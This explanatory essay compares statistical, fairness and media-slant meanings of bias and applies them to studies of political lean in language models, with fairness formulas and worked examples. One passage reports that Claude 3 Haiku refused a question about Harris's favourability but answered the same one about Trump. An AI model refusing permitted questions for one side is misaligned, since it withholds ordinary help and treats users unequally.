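# Statistical bias, fairness and media bias: how each judges whether a language model is partisan

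## Three meanings of bias and the question they are used to answer

Bias, in the broadest sense, is a tendency to depart from some standard in one direction rather than another. The word has separate technical uses in statistics, in research on the fairness of machine-learning systems, and in criticism of the press. People now use all three senses in arguments about whether language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write answers to prompts, are politically biased. The answer depends on the baseline, the standard from which a departure counts as bias, and the three fields use different baselines.

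Statisticians, fairness researchers and media critics use different tests for whether a chatbot is partisan, meaning that it favours a party or political side. If the subject were the minimum wage, a statistician would ask the chatbot many times a question with a known answer, such as how many workers earn the legal minimum, and compare the average reply with the official count. A fairness researcher would request two essays, one for raising the minimum wage and one against, and check whether they were equally good. A media critic might need only a single overview, and would look at which studies it cited, whether it put the gains to workers in the first paragraph and the risk to jobs in the last, and whether it used one side's vocabulary. A chatbot can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

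In statistics, bias is the difference between the average of an estimate and the true value it estimates. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is biased, while one whose readings scatter evenly around the right weight is only imprecise, because its errors cancel over many weighings. Similarly, Emory and Grossman (2026) point out in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* that mistakes in large training sets tend to skew in different directions and so do little damage, unless they are extreme or many of them skew the same way. Bias in this sense doesn't depend on motive or on whether anyone is harmed, but it does require a true value, which many political questions lack.

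In machine-learning fairness, bias means favouritism, or treating like cases differently because of the group or side they belong to. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave an early definition in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), calling systems biased if they "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". Yun, Wagner and Heilinger contrast this definition with the statistical one in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination* (2024). Researchers have mostly been concerned with race and sex, and they compare groups by statistics such as the rate of errors a system makes about each. The political version compares parties, or the supporters and opponents of a policy, instead.

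Press critics use "bias" to mean slant, the degree to which a text favours one political side. A writer can slant a text by selecting, omitting or emphasising facts, or by choice of words, even when every sentence is true. This may be the sense closest to everyday speech. Antony (2022), in *The Constructive Role of Bias in Human Life*, lists partisan news reporting, along with prejudice against religious and racial minorities, among the things that come to mind when people think of bias. Researchers have begun to look for slant in text written by models. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of model answers about international conflicts, checks, among other things, whether an answer describes the harm done by one side as "collateral damage" and the harm done by the other as "civilian casualties".

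### How a model comes to write political text

A political lean can enter a model's text at several stages. The earliest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of mostly web documents. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training sets of three open models and used two other language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents were politically engaged. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by a factor of between about 1.7 and 2.6. In a check against human labels on news articles, the sorting missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance is probably no smaller. The paper also found a correlation of 0.88 between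 the stances in the data and the models' stances on eight policy issues. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation cannot show that the data caused the stances.

Developers next tune the model on sample dialogues and on people's preferences between answers. In the one model whose tuning data Ceron and colleagues could examine, political documents were rarer at this stage but more lopsided, with about six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the dialogue set. Researchers disagree about which stage matters more. *MillStone* (2025) cites both a 2023 finding that politically biased pre-training data shift a model's outputs and David Rozado's 2024 finding that models are fairly neutral before tuning and lean left after it. The correlation that Ceron and colleagues report was already present in most models before tuning, which is evidence against tuning being the only cause.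 The effects of the two stages are also hard to separate, because developers often tune a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces the value biases of reward models to their own pre-training.

Instructions can also change a model's politics. The company that runs a chatbot usually writes a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before the user's messages, and a few sentences there can be enough. xAI publishes the system prompt for Grok 4, and *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested its method of detecting such changes on a copy rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. Users also supply instructions, sometimes without meaning to. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers used ChatGPT's memory and custom-instruction features to give it statements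 typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked eight questions on other topics. The answers followed the politics that the statements implied. Without any statements, they most resembled the answers for left-leaning users.

A chatbot's "default" lean depends on both the model and the setting, including the language of the prompt. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues had 11 models write passages for, against and neutral on 14 topics in 16 languages, and measured where each "neutral" passage fell between the other two. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of six chatbots before that year's Swedish election, found that instructions also matter, since the chatbots generally wrote for or against a position when told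 to, whatever their defaults.

Web search adds the political slant of the sources it retrieves. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that OpenAI's search-enabled models tended to cite left-leaning sources with high credibility ratings, though one site, the fact-checker PolitiFact, accounts for the peak of that distribution. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found a rightward tilt in Iceland. It matched 153 of a system's references to a national media survey, and 57% of them went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. The system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Stored information about the user can also affect which sources a chatbot cites. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that when a stored note identified the user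 as a Republican, the first three citations shifted rightward, equivalent to replacing about one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every five answers. That is an average over six models, only two of which showed a clear shift individually.

### Bias as a broken symmetry

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that a biased coin, a biased referee and a biased judge all depart systematically from a norm or standard of correctness. A biased coin departs from the standard of landing heads as often as tails, and a referee who favours one team departs from the norm of impartiality. Kelly adds that in typical cases the norm is a symmetry, which requires people to "treat like cases alike, for some contextually relevant respect of likeness" (quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Bias*).

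Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, apply the idea to AI and define bias as the "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". They prefer this to defining bias as any deviation from a standard, which is too broad. Burglary, for example, deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour, but people don't call it a bias.

All three senses fit the definition. An estimate is statistically unbiased when its errors above and below the true value balance out. A chatbot is fair between two parties if swapping their names in a request does not change the quality of the reply. A news summary is free of slant if it gives a fact that helps the left the same prominence as an equally relevant fact that helps the right. Each sense involves a different symmetry, and a model can satisfy one while violating another.

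Broken symmetries are common, and most do no harm. A model that associates "prostate" more strongly with "male" than with "female" is biased by this definition, but the association is accurate. Waters and Honenberger contrast it with a model that associates "doctor" more strongly with "male", which they think developers should correct. Language models also need some asymmetry to work because, as Emory and Grossman note, a system that treated every word as equally likely would produce random words. Statisticians sometimes add bias on purpose. For example, discarding extreme observations can bias an estimate slightly but reduce its variance enough to lower the total error.

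Waters and Honenberger give three grounds for calling an asymmetry unacceptable: it makes a representation less accurate, it distributes something unfairly, or it breaks a valid rule of procedure, such as the laws of probability. Statisticians are concerned with the first ground and fairness researchers with the second. Media bias doesn't correspond to a single ground, because a one-sided selection of true facts may mislead readers about the whole, treat one side unfairly and break an editor's rules at the same time.

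Whether a bias is wrong also depends on its purpose and on how openly it is used. Emory and Grossman imagine a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly uses it in a game cheats the other players. Students do nothing wrong by using an identical die if their teacher rewards the whole class for every six and lets them use any means they like. By the same reasoning, a campaign assistant that a party openly offers as its own may be as partisan as the party likes, but the same text from a chatbot its maker advertises as neutral is open to criticism.

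Kelly's account has trouble with consistent mistakes. The *Notre Dame* review describes a basketball referee who always blames the player with the ball for a collision, whichever team that player is on and even when the defender moved into the way. The calls depart systematically from the rules, yet the referee seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly, who raises similar cases about mispronunciation and long division, replies that the account is meant to sharpen the concept and need not match every ordinary use, but this does not satisfy the reviewer. Symmetry helps here only if one specifies which groups are being compared, because the referee treats the two teams alike but not attackers and defenders. Similarly, a statistician would find bias in a chatbot that overstated every senator's age by two years, but neither party would have grounds for complaint.

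### Describing a departure and condemning it

People use "bias" descriptively, to report a departure from a standard, and normatively, to call that departure wrong. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) starts from the descriptive use and defines bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. It cites US figures in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population as a whole, but whether either difference is wrong depends on a moral standard and on further facts, such as a history of discrimination.

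The standards can also conflict. To make a health care allocation system morally unbiased, a developer might train it on data altered to show the distribution that ought to exist, which would make the system statistically biased. Danks and London conclude that an accusation of bias is "uninformative" until the accuser names the standard and explains why departing from it is objectionable.

Philosophers disagree about whether "bias" can legitimately be used in a purely descriptive sense. In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker argues against recognising a separate, non-pejorative sense of the word. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies that not every non-evaluative use is a misuse. An auditor of chatbots can leave the question open if the report states clearly how the word is being used. Ceron and colleagues write about a model's "stances" instead, because readers often take "bias" to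 mean something that needs correcting.

Much of the research on language models is less careful. Yun and colleagues found that some studies compare a model with the world as it is. Samia Touileb and colleagues (2022), for example, reported that models tended to treat occupations as male-dominated when Norwegian statistics showed them to be balanced. Other studies compare a model with an ideal, such as freedom from stereotypes. Both kinds report "bias", although a model that matched the statistics perfectly would reproduce whatever inequality they record. Yun and colleagues argue that even the descriptive baseline is a normative choice, because it assumes that reproducing the status quo is desirable and because somebody has to pick the statistics. The point about picking statistics is hard to deny, but the point about the status quo seems too strong for measurement alone, since a researcher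 can record how far a model departs from labour statistics without wanting it to match them. That point does apply once the researcher calls the departure a fault.

The Swedish chatbots are a political example. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* reports that their output tended to converge on the positions of the Social Democrats, the country's largest party. Someone who thinks a chatbot should reflect the most widely supported position could accept that result, while someone who thinks it should treat all parties equally would object, even if the two agreed on every measurement. Kelly's account helps explain why such disputes tend to continue without being resolved. Kishore (2024), in a review of *Bias*, explains that on this account people judge who is biased partly from their own view of the subject, so a charge of bias invites a countercharge and each side may be reasonable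 in making it.

One remedy is to set the standard before measuring. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of the two online encyclopedias, used language models to grade articles for neutrality. Because neutrality "admits many interpretations", the instructions to the models included a definition based on Wikipedia's own policy. The study then repeated part of the grading without the definition, to check that it had not favoured Wikipedia.

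### Factual questions and values questions

The available standards depend on what someone asks the chatbot. A factual question is one that evidence could in principle settle, such as what share of American aerospace engineers are women. People can disagree on a values question, such as what that share ought to be, even when they agree about the facts. The distinction does not depend on how hard a question is, so a factual question is still factual even if poor evidence leaves it open for decades.

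Statistical bias applies only to factual questions, because only they have a true value to compare an estimate with. On a values question, an auditor can still check whether a model treats the two sides equally, whether its answers resemble public opinion, or whether it presents one side's considerations more prominently. Most political requests mix the two kinds of question. "Should the minimum wage go up?" contains a factual question about how many jobs would be lost and a values question about how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay. A chatbot that simply answers "yes" has taken a position on the values question, even if its estimate of the job losses is exactly right.

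## Bias as systematic error against a true value

Statisticians call any procedure that produces estimates an estimator. If X is the estimate and θ is the true value, the statistical definition of bias can be written as

bias = E[X] − θ

where E[X], the expected value of X, is the average over all the estimates that the procedure could produce. A language model is an estimator in this sense whenever someone asks it for a quantity, because it may give a different number each time.

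Estimates also go wrong through variance, the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Each error, X − θ, is the sum of two parts, X − E[X] and E[X] − θ. Squaring that sum and averaging it gives the mean squared error, and the cross term drops out because the deviations of X from its own mean average to zero. What remains is

E[(X − θ)²] = (E[X] − θ)² + E[(X − E[X])²] = bias² + variance

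Suppose unemployment is 4.0%. A chatbot that always answers 4.2% has a bias of 0.2 points and no variance, so its mean squared error is 0.04. Another chatbot answers 3.5% half the time and 4.5% the other half. It has no bias, but its mean squared error is 0.25, and every answer it gives is further from the true value than the biased chatbot's.

Statistical bias is easy to confuse with two related terms, sampling bias and inductive bias. Sampling bias arises when the method of collecting data makes some members of a population more likely than others to enter the sample. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that leads a learning system to favour one generalisation over another that fits its training data equally well. No system could learn from examples without such assumptions.

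### The case for using the truth as the baseline

Because the statistical definition of bias is exact, two auditors who agree on the question, how to ask it and the true value should get the same result, apart from chance variation, even if they vote for different parties. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the measurement. The measured bias also has a sign and a size, so a developer can tell whether a new version of a model is less biased than the last.

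The main appeal of defining political bias as systematic error against a true value is that a true answer never counts as biased just because it helps one side. If unemployment fell under a president, a chatbot that reports the fall correctly has an error of zero, even if the president's opponents dislike the answer. Definitions based on balance or readers' reactions can count such an answer as biased.

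*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) gives a political example from the 2024 US election. It compared a dataset of near-daily model predictions with five opinion polls. The models predicted how voters would answer an exit-poll question about whether they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. All nine model configurations with usable answers overstated Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. The error persisted in weekly averages, as one would expect of bias rather than variance, and web search did not correct it.

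The errors for Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on the poll. The models' predictions were too low compared with the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls and too high compared with the other three. So even on a factual question, the "true value" may be an estimate, and if the pollsters disagree by more than the model's error, nobody can be sure which way the model is biased. The error for Harris was large enough that the choice of poll did not matter.

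Parikh and colleagues warn against reading the result as a preference for Harris, since the models were predicting other people's opinions. They suggest that the models had less information about Harris, who had entered the race only months earlier, than about Trump, who had been in the news for a decade. They also found that one model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused the question about Harris but answered the one about Trump. The formula can't measure this difference in treatment because a refusal contains no number.

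### How zero bias can hide a partisan pattern

An average can conceal a political pattern completely. Imagine a model that overstates unemployment by 0.3 points under presidents of party A and understates it by 0.3 points under presidents of party B. If an auditor asks about the two parties equally often, the mean error is

½ × 0.3 + ½ × (−0.3) = 0

This model is unbiased by the definition, but it makes party A's record look 0.6 points worse relative to party B's than it was. If unemployment averaged 5.0% under A and 5.5% under B, the model would report 5.3% and 5.2%, wrongly showing lower unemployment under B.

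When the errors from all years are pooled, the partisan pattern appears as variance. The bias is zero, so the mean squared error of 0.09 is all variance. If the auditor analyses the same errors separately for each party's years, the variance is zero and the bias is +0.3 for one party and −0.3 for the other.

A statistician can find a partisan pattern in a model's errors by calculating bias separately for each party. However, the formula doesn't specify whether to group the answers by party, decade or region, and with enough groupings some gap will appear by chance. Statisticians choose parties because they believe a model should be equally accurate about each of them. That is a standard of fairness, like those researchers apply when they compare error rates between groups of people.

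Language models can be more accurate about some parties than others. *Polistemics* (2026) scored three models on the quality of their political information, using criteria such as faithfulness, calibration and impartiality. With good information, the scores for German parties were all between 94% and 99%. The gaps grew when the information was poor and were largest when it was absent, where a Qwen model scored 28 points lower on Die Linke, a left-wing party, than on the others. The gaps came mainly from faithfulness and calibration, and impartiality contributed little. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), another study of German parties, a GPT model showed no false beliefs about the two right-leaning parties, but some about parties on the left. The researchers attributed this to the model's firmer knowledge of the right-leaning parties. In both studies, a model could be less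 accurate about a party without any sign of hostility in its wording.

### Questions without a true value

The formula can't be applied to a values question because there is no agreed true value to use as θ. Some philosophers hold that moral questions have true answers, but to use those answers, an auditor would need a method of finding them that people on both sides accept.

Researchers who want a number anyway have to replace θ with something they can measure, usually public opinion or the centre of a political questionnaire. Either one gives a precise distance from the model, but that distance measures bias only if there is a reason why an unbiased model would match the substitute.

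### Public opinion as a substitute

The best-known work of the first kind is OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of the US public. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took the questions from 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that each model gave to every option, rather than a single answer, and compared the resulting distributions of opinion with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

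They called the match representativeness, and defined it as the average over all questions of

1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability that would turn one distribution into the other. The measure takes account of the order of the options. Suppose that there are four, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and that everyone in the survey chooses the first. A model that always chooses the second is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always chooses the last is three steps away and scores 0.

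All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models not tuned on human feedback were closest to moderates and people with lower incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberals, graduates and the well-off. All the models were poor matches for people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

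The scores that Santurkar and colleagues report for three OpenAI models complicate the idea that tuning made models liberal. The first two had no such tuning:

| Survey respondents | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

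The tuned model, text-davinci-003, is closer to liberals than to conservatives, but further from liberals than either untuned model is. This is because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, often the most common answer among liberals and moderates. For example, it put more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden, while real liberals disagree with one another. A high score is also poor evidence that a model reflects what people think. The best scores in the table belong to ada, a small and weak model, probably because answers spread across all the options are never very far from those of a divided public.

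Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones can do much better. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), a version of Claude 3.5 scored about 92 out of 100 for every age group, including people over 65. A much smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, scored 69 for adults under 30 and 62 for those over 65. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones, because the newer models wrote out the distributions as percentages and may have been forecasting the public's answers instead of giving their own.

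*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used the Pew questions to test models after further tuning on politically coded material. The gap between a model's match with the left and its match with the right was 0.073 after left-coded tuning on economic topics and 0.008 after right-coded tuning. Left-coded material about music had about the same effect as left-coded material about economics. These results suggest that a developer could remove the lean on this measure with a little tuning, but a model equally distant from both sides might still represent neither.

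Other researchers ask models to predict how particular people answered a survey. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested three recent models on questions including whether respondents agreed that vaccines are safe. All three were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats, and on the vaccine question party was the only characteristic linked to larger errors in every model after controlling for the others. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose predictions were also the most shifted towards scepticism about vaccines. This is statistical bias in the ordinary sense, because there is a true value, the answer each respondent gave. The study also found that prompt changes that improved predictions for individuals could worsen the match with the overall distribution of answers.

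Referendums are a more concrete record of public opinion than surveys. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the official summaries of 48 Swiss federal votes and told them to answer yes or no. GPT-5.4 agreed with the result in 97.9% of the votes and Grok in 60.4%. The models may have been recalling results from their training data instead of choosing policies. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement on votes held after a model's release, but the samples were as small as eight votes.

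A model's default answers may reflect the views of the few people who rated its answers during tuning. Comparing those answers with the public's makes that influence visible, which is a reasonable argument for publishing the comparison, but it doesn't show that a model that matched the public perfectly would be unbiased. Santurkar and colleagues warn that such a model would also reproduce the public's prejudices, and that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), Santurkar said that OpinionQA "is not a benchmark that should be optimized", and declined to call either a liberal or a conservative lean good or bad.

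A perfectly representative model could also give every user a one-sided answer. If 60% of the public supported a policy, the model could achieve a perfect score by endorsing it to six users in every ten and opposing it to the other four. A model that matches referendum results can side against almost half the voters, since the winning share in the Swiss votes was as low as 50.4%. Someone also has to choose the population, and a model that matched American opinion could be far from Swiss opinion. Either match would disappear if the public changed its mind and the model stayed the same.

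### The centre of a questionnaire as a substitute

The Political Compass test is an online questionnaire that dates from 2001. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. Many studies have placed language models in the libertarian-left quarter and treated the distance from the centre as a measure of bias. Lott's *About TrackingAI* describes a website that publishes chatbots' monthly average scores on the test, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used the test alongside a Pew quiz.

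Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues made the most influential criticism in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 of which forced the models to choose one of the four answers. When they gave ten models the options without forcing a choice, every model often failed to pick one, and four never picked any. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, 63 gave arguments for both sides. If a model normally presents both sides, the side it picks when forced to choose is weak evidence about its ordinary behaviour.

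They next asked two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to write freely about each proposition, for example in a blog post. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any proposition. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic score moved it to the right. Forced choices were therefore a poor guide to what the same models wrote, although the free-text answers were also constrained because the prompt still demanded a clear stance.

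Even a small change in wording, from asking for Mistral's "perspective" on a proposition to asking how it "perceives" it, moved the model's economic score from −3.6 to −6.0. For both models, the two most distant placements were further apart than the test's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local rather than global claims" about a model's opinions, meaning claims limited to the setting of the test. Translation adds another uncertainty. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared official versions of the questionnaire in different languages, but its main design can't separate a change in the model's behaviour from a difference between the translations.

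Other critics object to the compass test itself. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out that its makers have published little about how they developed or tested it, and that it includes an item on astrology. They gave 11 models both the test and political items from the World Values Survey, an established academic survey, using 30 versions of each prompt and mostly free-text answers. The compass test exaggerated the lean of some models, especially GPT-3.5. Even so, tuned models generally leaned left on the survey items too, untuned models were near the centre, and none was clearly on the right.

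That result partly answers Röttger and colleagues by showing that a leftward lean can persist in free text and across varied prompts. Two later studies also found leftward leans. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models raised in open-ended answers, how early they raised them and how fully they developed them. All eight models were libertarian-left on each measure, though the size of the lean varied. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play over several turns, and seven of its eight models leaned left, with scores between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 to +100. The exception, Grok, averaged about −8, which was not significantly different from zero. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the compass test as a consistent basis for comparing many models, while acknowledging that fixed choices miss much of what a model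 might write. The evidence supports using the test as a rough guide to the direction of a model's lean, but not as a measure of how partisan the model is.

The Swiss referendums give reason to doubt even the direction of a measured bias. Barmettler also gave 66 models the policy questionnaire that candidates answer before Swiss elections, and all of them fell to the left of the average member of parliament. Yet on the referendums, the eight leading models with usable answers were mostly closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. This may be because the models are cautious about change. Left-wing parties more often recommend changes to the law, so a model that rejects most proposals appears to move right. Grok voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer, and on 94% of those where yes was the conservative answer.

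Even if a better questionnaire gave stable scores that predicted behaviour, it would still be unclear why a score of zero should count as unbiased. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the scoring of the compass test by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. They note that there is no reason to think the test's centre is the average position of any population. Random answers also average out at the centre, and the researchers found that the smallest models probably scored near it because they responded weakly to the propositions, not because they were moderate. Strong views can also cancel out, as the errors about unemployment did, so a model that was far left on half the economic items and far right on the rest could score zero.

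A questionnaire's designers can give the centre a clearer meaning by tying it to a population, as the Pew Research Center (2012) did with a quiz whose midpoint was the average registered voter's score. But the centre then becomes another measure of public opinion, with the same difficulties, and Pew's midpoint describes American voters in the spring of 2012. The centre is also a political position. Switzerland has a party called Die Mitte ("the Centre"), and a model that agreed with it on every vote would be following a party line as closely as one that always agreed with the Social Democrats.

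## Fairness as equal treatment of people and viewpoints

In this sense, a system is biased if it treats two groups differently without a relevant reason. An auditor can test for this by comparing the groups with each other, without having to know where the political centre lies. Most formal work on this idea concerns systems that sort people, such as those that approve loans or predict which defendants will reoffend. These systems are easier to study than ones that write text, because each decision is a yes or a no and later events often show whether it was right.

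### Four definitions of fairness

Suppose a social media company uses a filter to flag misinformation. Let G be the party, A or B, that a post's author supports. Let Y be 1 if the post is false and 0 if it is true, and let Ŷ be 1 if the filter flags the post and 0 if it doesn't. P stands for probability, and a vertical bar means "given that".

The simplest definition, demographic parity, requires the filter to flag the same share of each party's posts:

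P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the same percentage of each group was approved. And if the groups repay their loans at different rates, a lender who predicted every default correctly would violate it, while hardly seeming to discriminate.

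They propose equalised odds instead, which compares only posts that are alike in being true or false:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

With y = 1, the formula compares detection rates, the share of each party's false posts that the filter catches. With y = 0, it compares false-alarm rates, the share of each party's true posts that the filter wrongly flags. A perfect filter always meets the condition, but so does one that never flags anything, so Hardt and colleagues look for the most accurate system that meets it.

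Predictive parity requires a flag to be equally reliable whichever party it falls on:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The quantity on each side is the filter's precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals, not group statistics. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to the other group:

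P(Ŷ[G←A] = y | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ[G←B] = y | X = x, G = A)

X stands for all the other information the system has about the person, and Ŷ[G←B] is the decision it would have made if the person's group had been B. The equation must hold for every possible decision y. Checking this requires a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about which facts cause which others. The auditor infers the person's background traits from the known facts, changes the group, and works out what else would have changed as a result, including the decision.

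In Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race, even if its formula doesn't use race. Deleting the group label from the data therefore doesn't guarantee fairness.

### A misinformation filter that passes one test and fails two

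In a hypothetical example, supporters of each party write 1,000 posts, and 20% of party A's posts and 10% of party B's are false. The filter flags 80% of false posts and 5% of true ones, whoever wrote them.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 200 | 100 |
| True posts | 800 | 900 |
| Correct flags (80% of false posts) | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong flags (5% of true posts) | 40 | 45 |
| All flags, as a share of 1,000 posts | 20% | 12.5% |
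| Precision | 160/200 = 80% | 80/125 = 64% |

The filter satisfies equalised odds exactly but violates demographic parity and predictive parity. Party A's supporters can correctly object that the filter flags their posts 1.6 times as often as party B's, while party B's supporters can correctly object that more than a third of the flags on their posts are mistakes, compared with a fifth for party A.

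The company could fix either violation, but only by creating another. To raise the precision for party B to 80% without catching fewer false posts, it would have to cut the wrong flags on B's posts from 45 to 20. The false-alarm rate would then be 2.2% for party B and 5% for party A, and the gap in overall flags would widen, with 20% of A's posts flagged and 10% of B's. To flag 20% of both parties' posts instead, the filter would have to flag another 75 of B's posts. If it caught no more false posts than before, all 75 would be true.

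The counts in the table don't show whether the filter is counterfactually fair. If changing an author's party means changing only a label on the account, any filter that ignores the label passes. But party membership may also influence which news sites people read and link to. If the imagined change includes those habits, the posts would change too, and a filter that responds to links could fail. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general point that nobody can apply the definition without first choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider.

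On the broader reading, a filter that made no mistakes would still be unfair if belonging to a party made people more likely to post falsehoods. Kusner and colleagues accept the equivalent result for loans, where they want lenders to ignore differences in default caused by prejudice outside the borrower's control. It is much less clear that a misinformation filter should ignore the effects of joining a party.

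### Why the definitions conflict

The trouble with the filter is a matter of arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an equation that links the error rates to the base rate p, which in this example is the share of a party's posts that are false:

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

For party A this gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, as in the table. If two groups have different base rates and the filter has the same precision for both, the false-alarm rate or the detection rate must differ between them, unless the filter's flags are always correct.

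Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data that ProPublica used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates.

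Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. Calibration within groups requires scores to match outcomes in each group, so 70% of the members who score 0.7 should turn out to be positive cases, such as people who reoffend. Balance for the positive class requires the positive cases in both groups to have the same average score, and balance for the negative class requires the same of the negative cases. All three can hold together only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

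A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of the positive cases and z the average score of the negative ones. The two balance conditions make x and z the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

p·x + (1 − p)·z = p

and therefore

(1 − p)·z = p·(1 − x)

If x is less than 1, then z / (1 − x) must equal p / (1 − p), which is impossible for two different values of p. The only solution is therefore x = 1 and z = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can approximately meet all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so the company could not solve the problem by replacing its filter with a panel of moderators.

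Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and the choice depends partly on whom a mistake harms. A reader who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, and so has reason to care about predictive parity. An author who has posted something true cares about the false-alarm rate. Suppose that each flag brings a 30-day suspension. Under the original filter, authors are suspended for an average of 1.5 days per true post, whichever party they support. If the company equalises precision in the way described above, the average stays at 1.5 days for party A's supporters and falls to about 0.7 days for party B's. Chouldechova uses this kind of gap in expected penalties to measure how a difference in error rates harms one group.

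### Unequal suspensions on Twitter

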